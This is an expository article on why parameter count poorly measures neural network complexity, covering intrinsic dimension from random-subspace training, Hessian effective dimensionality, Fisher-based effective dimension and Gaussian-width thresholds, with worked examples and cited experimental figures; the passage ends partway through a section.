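# Intrinsic Dimension and Other Measures of Neural Network Complexity

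## Why the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The number of parameters, D, is about a million in a small image classifier and many billions in a large language model. People often use D to measure a network's complexity since it is the easiest fact to find out, but it is a poor measure because a trained network usually depends on far fewer quantities than it has parameters. Researchers have proposed several ways of counting these quantities, and the results do not always agree.

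### The loss as a landscape

The training loss measures how badly the network does on the examples it learns from, often as the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Each setting of the D parameters has one loss, so for a network with two parameters one can draw the loss as a height above a flat map, with hills where the fit is bad and valleys where it is good. Training moves downhill on this landscape. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, point out that the architecture and dataset fix the whole landscape in advance, and training only explores it. They also warn that pictures from three dimensions can mislead when D is large.

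The population loss is the average loss over the whole distribution that the training examples come from. Parameters that minimize the training loss may not minimize the population loss. Researchers can't compute the population loss exactly, so they estimate it on test examples that they keep out of training. A network generalizes when it does about as well on new examples as on the training examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the generalization gap for classifiers as the difference between the true error rate and the error rate on the training data.

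The loss (a + b − 1)² over two parameters a and b is zero wherever a + b = 1, so its landscape is shaped like a gutter with a straight line as its floor. That line is the solution set, which contains all parameter settings that reach the lowest loss. It has dimension 1 in a space of dimension 2. The difference, its codimension, is 1 because a solution has to meet one independent constraint. The sublevel set, which contains all settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest, is a strip of width √(2ε) around the line. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues h_i give the curvature in each of D perpendicular directions. On the gutter's floor, they are 4 across the line and 0 along it. The Hessian rank, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, is 1, the same as the codimension.

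Adding a third parameter c that does not enter the loss turns the line into a plane and the strip into a slab, and gives the Hessian another eigenvalue of 0. D rises to 3, but the codimension is still 1. For the loss a² + b² over the same three parameters, the solution set is the c axis and the sublevel set is a solid rod of radius √ε. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 0, so the codimension is 2. Both landscapes have D = 3, so the number of parameters cannot distinguish them.

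### Why people count parameters

The habit of measuring complexity by counting parameters comes from classical statistics, where it works well. A ninth-degree polynomial always fits a set of points at least as well as a straight line, so choosing by fit alone favors the largest model. *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) proposed a correction based on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The correction subtracts (D/2) log n from the log-likelihood, where D is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points, and the model with the highest result is chosen. This rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). An earlier rule by Hirotugu Akaike subtracts D instead, so Schwarz's rule penalizes parameters more heavily when n is at least 8.

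The term (D/2) log n comes from approximating the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. It is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter settings, weighted by a prior distribution. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) gives the derivation. With many data points, only settings close to the best fit contribute to the average. There, the log-likelihood is shaped like an upside-down bowl whose curvature grows in proportion to n. The average therefore reduces to a Gaussian integral whose width in each direction shrinks like 1/√n. In D directions, its volume shrinks like n^(−D/2), whose logarithm is −(D/2) log n. Each parameter therefore adds ½ log n to the penalty because the data narrow its range by a factor of √n.

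This argument assumes that the loss curves upward in all D directions around its minimum. If the loss is flat in some directions, the complexity penalty counts some parameters that the data do not constrain at all.

Learning theory gives another reason to count parameters. Its classical measure of a class of functions is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, n, then low training error guarantees low true error, with high probability. For neural networks, the VC dimension is related to the number of weights, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, so it gives no useful guarantee for a network with far more weights than examples.

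### Where the count goes wrong

The simplest counterexample is a model whose prediction is the sum of its parameters, which *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) mentions as a degenerate case. With a thousand parameters, the model outputs w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀ for every input, so it can only predict a constant, which a model with one parameter can also do. With a thousand data points, BIC subtracts about 3,454 from the score of the large model and about 3.5 from the score of the small one, even though the two make the same predictions and the large model's solution set has codimension 1.

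The same thing happens in models that statisticians use every day. Drton and Plummer consider a mixture of two bell curves of known width, which has three parameters: the two means and the share of the data that belongs to each curve. They simulated samples of 50 to 100 points and measured how twice the log of the ratio between the marginal likelihood and the likelihood of the true distribution changes with the sample size n. When the data came from two bell curves, it fell by 2.98 for each unit of log n, close to the 3 that the parameter count predicts. When the data came from a single bell curve, it fell by only 1.62, and the exact theory gives 1.5. The model and its D were the same in both runs, but in the second, many parameter settings describe the true distribution equally well. The two means can coincide, which makes the share arbitrary, or one share can be zero, which makes the corresponding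 mean arbitrary.

A model is singular if different parameters can give the same function, or if its Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameters, is not of full rank. Neural networks are singular because swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the function, and if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) describes a corrected formula for singular models that replaces D/2, half the number of parameters, with a geometric quantity called the learning coefficient, λ.

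A family of functions with few parameters can also be very complex. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because for any number of points, there is some set of that size that the curves can separate in every possible way if α can be made large enough. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this old example to argue that the same family of functions can be parametrized in many ways, and that a given parametrization need not reflect how flexible the family is.

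Neural networks with more parameters than data points often generalize well, which is the best-known problem with using the number of parameters to measure complexity. Geometry explains part of this. Fitting a data point exactly means satisfying one equation, that the output equals the label, and each equation normally removes one dimension from the space of parameters. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) makes this precise for smooth networks with squared error and one output per example. If the number of parameters D is larger than the number of data points n, and an exact fit exists, then the set of exact solutions has dimension D − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. At a typical solution, the Hessian of the loss has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zero eigenvalues. Extra parameters therefore add dimensions to the solution set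 without adding constraints. This does not explain why training should find a solution that generalizes well, because solutions that fit the training data exactly may still give different predictions on new inputs, as *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) points out.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. One architecture, a version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights, fitted the training data perfectly both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, about what guessing would achieve. Neither run used weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero) or altered copies of the images, so neither can explain the difference.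 Any measure that depends only on D, n and the architecture has the same value for both networks, even though only the one trained on true labels generalized.

The codimension of the exact solution set fails this test too, because in Cooper's theorem it equals n whatever the labels are. A better measure has to depend on something else, such as how sharply the loss rises around a solution or the volume of parameter settings that are nearly as good.

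Extra parameters can make a language model worse, but whether they do depends on how it is trained. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion weights repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, much as classical statistics would suggest. When they tuned the weight decay for each size, to over 30 times the usual value for the largest models, the loss on new text fell steadily as the models grew. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same with 100 million tokens in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. A model with 257 million weights had a loss on new text of 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with a strong one, and a model with 1.4 billion weights reached 3.347 with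 strong weight decay.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) notes that many large language models do not have more parameters than data. The standard recipe for efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Wilson still calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity. On this view, complexity depends on how the parameters control the function, and a network with billions of parameters can be simple in the exact sense that it compresses to a small file.

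### Five other measures

Five measures try to do better. They ask different questions, and their answers come in different units.

| Measure | Question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | How large must a random subspace of the parameters be for training inside it to reach a set performance? | Dimensions |
| Effective dimensionality of the Hessian | In roughly how many directions does the loss curve more sharply than a chosen cut-off? | Dimensions, fractions included |
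| Local learning coefficient (λ) | How fast does the volume of nearby settings with excess loss below ε shrink as ε goes to zero? | Half-dimensions: λ is D/2 in a regular model |
| Description length | How many bits does it take to send the model together with the data encoded by means of it? | Bits |
| Counts from pruning or quantizing | How many weights can one delete, or how coarsely can one round them, before performance drops? | Weights kept, or bits |

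A model that outputs the sum of its 1,000 parameters, fitted by squared error, is simpler than a real network, but it shows how misleading the parameter count can be. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a random line almost surely crosses the solution set. Its effective dimensionality is just under 1 for a small cut-off, and its learning coefficient λ is ½, whereas a regular model with the same number of parameters D would have λ = D/2 = 500.

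The term "intrinsic dimension" is also used for datasets and for activations, the numbers that a layer of a network computes for each input. There it means the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud of data. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have thousands of pixels each, but they differ only in the angle of the cup, so their intrinsic dimension in this sense is 1. Li and colleagues measure a different quantity, which belongs to the space of parameters. Replacing the labels of an image dataset with random ones leaves the intrinsic dimension of the images unchanged, but a network then needs far more random directions in parameter space to fit the labels.

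## Intrinsic dimension as the smallest random subspace that works

Researchers measure intrinsic dimension by letting a network's parameters change in only a few random directions during training, and adding directions until the network performs well enough. Li and colleagues introduced the measure with a small problem whose intrinsic dimension they could calculate.

### A problem with ten constraints

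The problem has 1,000 parameters in ten blocks of 100. The parameters in the first block must sum to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on up to 10. The loss is the squared error of the ten sums. Within a block, one can change 99 parameters freely and use the last one to restore the sum, so the solutions form an affine subspace with 10 × 99 = 990 dimensions and codimension 1,000 − 990 = 10.

Li and colleagues define intrinsic dimension as this codimension. If s is the dimension of the solution set, then

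D = d_int + s,

which here gives 1,000 = 10 + 990. Nobody can work out s for a real neural network by algebra like this, so they estimate d_int by training. The estimate and the codimension can differ widely, so it helps to keep the name "intrinsic dimension" for the result of the experiment.

### Training in a random subspace

The experiment goes as follows.

1. Draw a random starting point θ₀, a vector of D weights, in the way one would normally initialize the network. Freeze it.
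2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and scale each column to length 1. Each column is a direction in parameter space. Freeze P too.
3. Set the network's weights to θ₀ + Pθ, where θ is a list of d numbers that all start at zero.
4. Train only θ. By the chain rule, its gradient is the ordinary gradient of the loss multiplied by the transpose of P, so standard training methods still work.
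5. Repeat with larger d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of a baseline, usually the best network from ordinary training. The smallest d that does so is the intrinsic dimension.

All D weights still change during training, but only in d independent ways, because changing one number in θ shifts every weight in fixed proportions. If d = D and P is the identity matrix, the procedure is ordinary training. Starting from θ₀ instead of zero keeps the benefit of a good initialization. It also avoids coincidences in which the subspace and the solution set both pass through the origin or line up with the same axes.

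In the problem with ten sums, substituting θ₀ + Pθ for the parameters gives ten linear equations in d unknowns. Because θ₀ and P are random, the equations almost surely have no solution when d is below 10, since they outnumber the unknowns, and almost surely have a solution when d is 10 or more. Li and colleagues ran the experiment and scored each run by exp(−loss), which is 1 for a perfect solution. Solutions first appeared at d = 10, as expected.

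A random subspace with fewer than 10 dimensions can still reduce the error. On average, d random directions can remove a fraction d/10 of the starting squared error, so nine directions leave a tenth of it. If that much error is acceptable, nine directions are usually enough, even though the codimension is 10.

The same thing happens on a much larger scale with neural networks, where 90% of the baseline is a generous tolerance. The parameter settings that meet it form a region with some thickness in every direction, unlike the thin set of exact solutions. Fitting 50,000 training examples exactly imposes at least 50,000 equations, by the count in Cooper's theorem, yet Li and colleagues reached 90% on a dataset of that size with 750 directions. The 750 therefore cannot be the codimension of the set of exact fits, and instead describes how easily a good enough network can be found in a random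 subspace.

### The measurements of 2018

Li and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension for image classifiers and a few control tasks. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. LeNet is a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image.

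| Task | Network | D | Intrinsic dimension | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 | 3.2% |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | Fully connected, deeper and wider | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
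| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 | Over 40% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Walking humanoid | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 | 0.4% |
| Atari Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

**Architecture.** On MNIST, LeNet has an intrinsic dimension of 290, less than half that of the fully connected network. Each of LeNet's filters covers only a small patch of the image at a time, and all patches share the same filter weights. Li and colleagues removed these two features, separately and together, to see how they affected the intrinsic dimension. Giving each patch its own weights raised it to 600. Keeping the shared weights but letting the filters cover the whole image raised it to 425. Removing both features raised it to 2,000. Both features therefore build in something about images that the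 network would otherwise have to learn.

**Shuffled pixels.** The researchers applied one random rearrangement of the pixels to every image. A fully connected network has no built-in order for its inputs, so its intrinsic dimension stayed at 750. LeNet's filters rely on neighboring pixels belonging together, and its intrinsic dimension rose from 290 to 1,400. The paper's supplement instead lists 275 for LeNet before shuffling and 650 after. LeNet's intrinsic dimension more than doubles in both sets of figures, but only the 1,400 supports the further claim that LeNet becomes worse suited to the task than a fully connected network.

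**Shuffled labels.** A network can't learn anything from random labels that helps it classify new images, so Li and colleagues required 90% accuracy on the training images instead of on held-out ones. They used a network with five hidden layers of 400 units, whose intrinsic dimension with the true labels was also about 750. With random labels it was 190,000, about 250 times as high, or 3.8 trained numbers per label. The change of criterion probably explains little of this gap, because a network that classifies 90% of new digits correctly normally does about as well on the digits it trained on. Intrinsic dimension thus distinguishes a network that learned real labels from one that memorized random ones, which D and n fail to do in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

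Memorizing fewer random labels took fewer directions, but the number fell less than proportionally. Memorizing half of the training labels took 130,000 directions, and memorizing a tenth took 90,000, or 18 per label. Li and colleagues suggest that a network that memorizes many labels reuses some of the same machinery across them, though they say the best interpretation is not yet clear.

CIFAR-10 has about ten times the intrinsic dimension of MNIST for both kinds of network, even though its target accuracy was lower. The target was 90% of the baseline accuracy, which for LeNet is about 99% on MNIST digits and only about 58% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Comparisons between networks can also mislead when their baselines differ. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) needed only 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach LeNet's target, but 20,000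 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, much higher accuracy.

The ImageNet figure is only a lower limit. With 500,000 directions, SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, classified 34.34% of validation images correctly. Ordinary training gave 55.5%, so the target was about 50%. The experiment can't show whether ImageNet takes that many directions or whether training in such a large random subspace went badly.

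Li and colleagues also compared the intrinsic dimensions of different kinds of tasks, and concluded that balancing a pendulum is about 100 times easier than classifying MNIST digits. Such comparisons are shaky, because when the same researchers measured almost the same balancing task in another simulator, with a larger network and a different learning algorithm, they got an intrinsic dimension of 25 instead of 4.

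Recent studies have repeated the procedure outside image classification. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained small networks to satisfy a differential equation instead of matching labels, and judged them by their final loss. On a one-dimensional problem, training along 10 random directions did as well as training all 480 weights. On a harder problem, the deformation of an elastic disk, about 50 directions did nearly as well as training all 775. These figures are rough because they tried only five subspace sizes on each problem.

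Shoaib and Li (2026), in *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks*, compared three networks, each with about 85,000 weights, that predict the properties of materials from the arrangement of their atoms. When predicting the band gap, an electronic property, one network came within 10% of its own full-training error in a subspace of about D/10 dimensions, while the other two needed about D/2. Shoaib and Li conclude that the measured dimension depends on the combination of model, dataset, task and training method. The pendulum figures are consistent with this.

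### Why the result is an upper estimate

If training reaches the target in a subspace of dimension d, then d dimensions are enough, but a failed run does not prove that d dimensions are too few. The smallest d at which training succeeds is therefore an upper estimate of how many dimensions a network needs to reach that target.

One reason is that training may miss a solution that the subspace contains. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, distinguish whether a random subspace meets the low-loss region from whether gradient-based training finds a point where they meet. The distinction doesn't matter in the problem with ten sums, because the loss inside any subspace is a simple bowl and training can always reach the bottom, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021),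 in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, could only record the best loss that their optimizer found in each subspace, so they treat their success rates as approximate lower bounds on how often the subspace contains a solution.

It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. In *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020) trained fully connected networks with 250 random directions. With fixed directions, the networks reached 81% of the accuracy of ordinary training on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. Drawing 250 new directions at every step raised these figures to 96% and 84%. They conclude that keeping the directions fixed harms optimization. But with new directions at every step, the weights can move far outside any 250-dimensional subspace, so the better results don't show that the fixed subspaces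 contained good solutions that training missed.

The shape of the solution set also affects how large d must be. If the set is an infinite flat hyperplane, a random subspace almost surely meets it as soon as d reaches the codimension. A curved or bounded set is easier to miss. For example, the two-parameter loss (a² + b² − 1)² has as its solution set a circle of radius 1, which has codimension 1. A random line through a starting point inside the circle always crosses it. If the starting point is at distance 2 from the center, a random line crosses the circle only a third of the time, and at distance 10 only about 6% of the time. Succeeding reliably from outside the circle requires d = 2, one more than the codimension.

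Which random subspace is drawn seems to matter less for neural networks than in this example. Li and colleagues trained each of 20 networks three times at every d and found little variation between runs. Larsen and colleagues found that the chance of success jumps from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of d, at a threshold that depends on the target loss and the starting point. They explain this by the geometry of the low-loss region.

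Random directions are also far from the best ones. Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, trained a small residual network with 78,330 weights on CIFAR-10, saved its weights after each of 30 passes through the data, and extracted the 15 directions along which the weights had moved most. They then retrained the network from the same starting point in only those 15 directions. It reached 85.18% accuracy on the test images, slightly more than the 83.84% from ordinary training. Training in 7,982 fixed random directions gave 58.35%. Larsen and colleagues got similar results for several networks, using 20 to 60 directions chosen from an earlier training run.

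The network's true intrinsic dimension is not 15, because the chosen directions already contain much of what the first run learned from the data. If directions could be chosen this way, one could always use the line from the starting point to a trained network, and every problem would have dimension 1. Drawing the directions at random, without looking at the data, prevents this and allows problems to be compared.

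Researchers working with large language models often use directions that are neither fully random nor taken from an earlier run on the same task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) notes that training in a random subspace of all the weights can be difficult and work poorly for larger models, and instead counts the weights of small add-on matrices. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers in a model with over 7 billion weights, raising its score on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%. Those numbers control changes along the dominant directions of the model's existing weight matrices, which reflect its earlier training, so 13 is not an intrinsic dimension in the sense of Li and colleagues.

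## Effective dimensionality of the Hessian and how it predicts subspace size

Measuring intrinsic dimension takes many training runs. The Hessian at a single trained solution gives another count of the quantities a network depends on. If the loss is close to quadratic, this count also predicts roughly how large a random subspace has to be.

### From Hessian rank to a soft count

The Hessian rank is a fragile count, because an eigenvalue of 0.000001 adds as much to it as an eigenvalue of 100. Suppose a quadratic loss has D = 1,000 parameters and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.001. The rank is 1,000, even though moving one unit from the minimum raises the loss by 50 in a steep direction and by only 0.0005 in a shallow one.

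Effective dimensionality gives each direction a fraction instead of a yes or no:

N_eff(z) = Σ h_i/(h_i + z),

where the sum runs over all D eigenvalues and z is a positive cut-off. A direction whose curvature is ten times z counts as 0.91, one whose curvature equals z counts as ½, and one with a tenth of that curvature counts as 0.09. In the example, N_eff is 10.9 at z = 1. It rises towards the Hessian rank as z goes to zero, so a value of N_eff means little without its z.

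The formula assumes that no eigenvalue is negative. Where the loss curves downward in some direction, the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, so researchers either drop them or use a related matrix that has none. N_eff also depends on how the network is parameterized, so Maddox and colleagues compare it only between models with the same parameterization.

### Where the formula comes from

According to Maddox and colleagues, Gull used effective dimensionality for Bayesian image reconstruction in 1989, and MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. MacKay used it to measure how many directions in parameter space the data had determined. Linear regression shows why the formula measures this.

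Suppose each output is a weighted sum of D features plus Gaussian noise of known variance, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance α². Let h_i be the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood, which excludes the prior.

1. For Gaussian distributions, precisions (inverse variances) add. Along the i-th eigenvector the prior has precision 1/α² and the data contribute h_i, so the variance after seeing the data is 1/(h_i + 1/α²).
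2. Dividing by the prior variance α² gives the fraction of the variance that remains, (1/α²)/(h_i + 1/α²).
3. The data have therefore removed the fraction h_i/(h_i + 1/α²).
4. Adding up these fractions over all directions gives N_eff(z) with z = 1/α².

If one measures a single weight n times, with noise and prior both of variance 1, then h = n and the fraction is n/(n + 1). One measurement therefore removes half of the uncertainty, and nine remove 90%. The curvature grows with n because the log-likelihood is a sum over data points. If the loss is an average over them instead, the equivalent cut-off is 1/(nα²).

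Maddox and colleagues prove that in linear regression with fewer data points (n) than weights (D), at least D − n directions keep exactly their prior variance, so N_eff can't exceed n. Neural networks have no such exact formula, but the same researchers found a similar pattern in a small experiment, where they trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points in the plane. When they moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the 500 directions of lowest curvature, the label of every point stayed the same. Moving the weights by only 0.1 within the three directions of highest curvature changed the decision boundary substantially.

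### Other effective ranks

Several other quantities go by names like "effective rank". One, which Cheng and colleagues call the stable rank, is the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by the largest eigenvalue. Another is the exponential of the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i, where the probabilities p_i are the eigenvalues divided by their sum. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both quantities equal k.

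For the spectrum with ten steep directions, the stable rank is 10.01 and the entropy version is 10.12. For 1,000 eigenvalues that fall off as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the stable rank is 7.5 and the entropy version is 180, so the two are not interchangeable. Neither measure has a cut-off or changes when the loss is multiplied by a constant. This makes them convenient summaries of a spectrum's shape, but they don't measure how the number of relevant directions grows as the target loss falls.

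### The Fisher information matrix

Some researchers count directions with the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian. To compute it, one takes an input, draws an output from the model's predicted distribution, and multiplies the gradient of that output's log-probability by its transpose. The Fisher matrix is the average of these products over inputs and outputs. Under mild smoothness conditions, averaging the negative second derivatives of the log-probability gives the same matrix.

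When the training loss is the average negative log-likelihood per example, its Hessian averages the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood over the outputs in the training data. The Fisher information matrix averages the same second derivatives over outputs drawn from the model. If both use the same inputs, the two matrices are equal when the second derivatives do not depend on the output, as in linear regression. They also agree, with enough data, when the model's predicted distribution is the true one.

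For a neural network f trained with half the squared error, the Hessian is the average of

∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f,

and the Fisher matrix, for noise of variance 1, is the average of the first term alone. The second term vanishes when the network fits every training example exactly. For example, let f = w² with one weight and one target, y = 1. At the solution w = 1, both matrices equal 4. At w = 0, the Hessian is −2 and the Fisher matrix is 0. The Fisher matrix never has negative eigenvalues, which makes it a common substitute for the Hessian away from a minimum.

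Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, use the Fisher matrix to measure distances in parameter space, so that two settings are far apart if data can easily tell them apart. They then ask how many boxes with sides of about 1/√n it takes to cover the space, since n observations can't resolve anything much finer. The effective dimension is the logarithm of the number of boxes divided by the logarithm of 1/side, as in the definition of a fractal dimension. If the Fisher matrix is the same everywhere, and one rescales it so that its eigenvalues f_i add up to D, their formula reduces to

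Σ log(1 + n f_i/2π) / log(n/2π).

Only eigenvalues above about 2π/n contribute much to the effective dimension, so 2π/n acts as a cut-off that falls as the dataset grows. The effective dimension still differs from N_eff at the same cut-off. If the Fisher matrix has the spectrum with ten steep directions and n is 60,000, the effective dimension is about 269, while N_eff(2π/n) is about 906. Each of the 990 small eigenvalues is nearly ten times the cut-off and adds 0.9 to N_eff, but only 0.26 to the effective dimension, because the box count is measured on a logarithmic scale. The ten large eigenvalues add 1.5 each to the effective dimension. If no eigenvalue is zero, the effective dimension approaches D as n grows. In simulations with small networks, Berezniuk and colleagues found that n must be very large to get close to D when the eigenvalues are spread widely.

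Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, changed this definition in two ways. They replaced n/2π with γn/(2π log n), where γ is a constant of at most 1, and they averaged over a small ball around the trained weights instead of over the whole parameter space. The second change makes the measure depend on what the network learned. They computed it for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and divided it by D. At a fixed network size, this ratio rose with the generalization error as they randomized more of the training labels, from 20% to 100%. The ratio fell as they made the networks larger, but this is weaker evidence, since a larger D can lower the ratio by itself.

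Abbas and colleagues also prove a bound on the generalization error near a given parameter setting. The theorem assumes that the Fisher matrix has full rank everywhere, which is false for singular models such as neural networks, though they note that one can relax this condition. A more serious problem is that the theorem requires the parameter setting to be fixed before the data are drawn. Training uses the data to choose the setting, so the bound does not directly apply to a trained network.

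### A sharp threshold for random subspaces

Larsen and colleagues found that the success rate jumps suddenly as d grows, and the connection between curvature and intrinsic dimension starts from this result. They trained two small convolutional networks and a 20-layer residual network three to ten times at each d. They defined the threshold d* as the smallest d at which the success rate is at least 1 − δ, usually with δ = 0.1. The threshold was higher for higher target accuracies.

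In some runs, they then added what they call burn-in, training all the weights for 4, 8 or 16 steps before fixing a random subspace through the point they had reached. For high target accuracies, more burn-in generally meant a lower threshold, but one of the convolutional networks gained nothing from burn-in on MNIST.

Both results follow from how large the sublevel set looks from the starting point. The further away a set is, the fewer random directions lead to it, as with the circle in the previous section. To measure this apparent size, Larsen and colleagues project the sublevel set onto a sphere of radius 1 around the start and compute its Gaussian width. The Gaussian width w of a set S is

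w(S) = E[max over x in S of g·x],

where g is a vector of D independent standard normal numbers and E is the average over g. It measures how far the set extends in a typical random direction. A solid ball of radius r with k dimensions has a width of about r√k, so on the unit sphere, w² behaves like a dimension.

A theorem by Yehoram Gordon states that a random subspace of dimension d through the center of the sphere probably misses a set S on the sphere if D − d is larger than w². For sets that are convex on the sphere, later work proves the converse, that the subspace probably hits S if D − d is smaller than w². The threshold is therefore

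d* = D − w².

For an infinite flat set with k dimensions, w² is about k, so the threshold is again the codimension, D − k. A bounded set has a smaller w² and so a higher threshold, which falls as the starting point moves closer to the set. Burn-in presumably works this way. Relaxing the loss target enlarges the set, which also lowers the threshold.

Gordon's inequality gives the probability of a miss as at least

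1 − 3.5 exp(−(k/√(k + 1) − w)²/18), with k = D − d.

This bound is too loose to explain the sharp jumps in the experiments. For a network with 25,600 weights and a threshold of 600, the expression is negative even at d = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Cheng and colleagues use a newer theorem about convex cones. It shows that the width of the jump grows only like √d* when d* is small compared with D. For a threshold of 600, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 90% at d = 750 and at most 10% at d = 450. However, it requires a convex target, and the sublevel sets of neural network losses are generally not convex.

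### From Gaussian width to N_eff

Nobody can compute the Gaussian width of a real network's sublevel set directly, but the width has a simple approximation when the loss is a quadratic bowl. Let the loss be ½ Σ h_i x_i², with the minimum at the origin and all h_i positive, and let training start at distance R from the minimum. The set of points with loss at most ε is an ellipsoid whose radius along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian is r_i = √(2ε/h_i), so directions with lower curvature have longer axes.

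Larsen and colleagues bound the squared Gaussian width of this ellipsoid between c Σ r_i² and Σ r_i². In their lemma, the constant c is √(2/π), but the proof supports only 2/π, or about 0.64. This doesn't affect the approximation that follows, which sets c to 1. The approximation is accurate when many axes of similar length contribute to the sum.

The next step is to look at the ellipsoid from the starting point. In a space with many dimensions, most axes are nearly perpendicular to the line from the start to the minimum. The tip of the i-th axis is then at distance √(R² + r_i²) from the start, so on the unit sphere the axis has a length of about r_i/√(R² + r_i²). This gives

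w² ≈ Σ r_i²/(R² + r_i²).

Because D is a sum of D ones, subtracting w² from D gives

d* ≈ Σ [1 − r_i²/(R² + r_i²)] = Σ R²/(R² + r_i²).

Substituting r_i² = 2ε/h_i and multiplying the top and bottom of each fraction by h_i/R² gives

d* ≈ Σ h_i/(h_i + 2ε/R²) = N_eff(2ε/R²).

Cheng and colleagues do the same algebra and call the result an effective rank. It has exactly the form of MacKay's effective dimensionality, with a cut-off of 2ε/R², where ε is the loss tolerance and R is the distance to the minimum. Moving a distance R along a direction with curvature h raises the loss by ½hR², which is more than ε exactly when h is above the cut-off. The formula therefore counts the directions in which an error of size R would raise the loss by more than ε.

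For the spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of 0.001, starting at distance R = 10, the formula gives the following.

| Tolerance ε | Cut-off 2ε/R² | From steep directions | From shallow directions | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 10.0 | 495.0 | 505 |

The Hessian rank is 1,000 in every row. The ten steep directions always count almost fully, and the increase comes from shallow directions that matter only at a strict tolerance. Reducing the starting distance R has a similar effect to loosening the tolerance. For ε = 0.5, starting at R = 5 instead of 10 raises the cut-off to 0.04 and lowers the prediction from 100 to 34, which is consistent with the burn-in experiments.

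The projection slightly understates the ellipsoid's size, because the outermost point visible from the start is where a line from the start is tangent to the surface, not the tip of the axis. N_eff is therefore an approximate upper estimate of the threshold. Larsen and colleagues simulated quadratic bowls with two kinds of spectrum and found that the estimate was closest for small ε and looser when the start was close to the minimum.

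In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted the theory to pruning. They found that the Hessian spectrum limits how many weights one can delete at once before retraining, and that a flatter loss landscape allows one to delete more.

### Why the direction to the solution matters

The formula N_eff(2ε/R²) uses the distance from the start to the minimum but not the direction. If the two differ mostly along shallow directions, the initial loss is already low, so there is little to correct. Cheng and colleagues therefore include the displacement Δ_i along each eigenvector.

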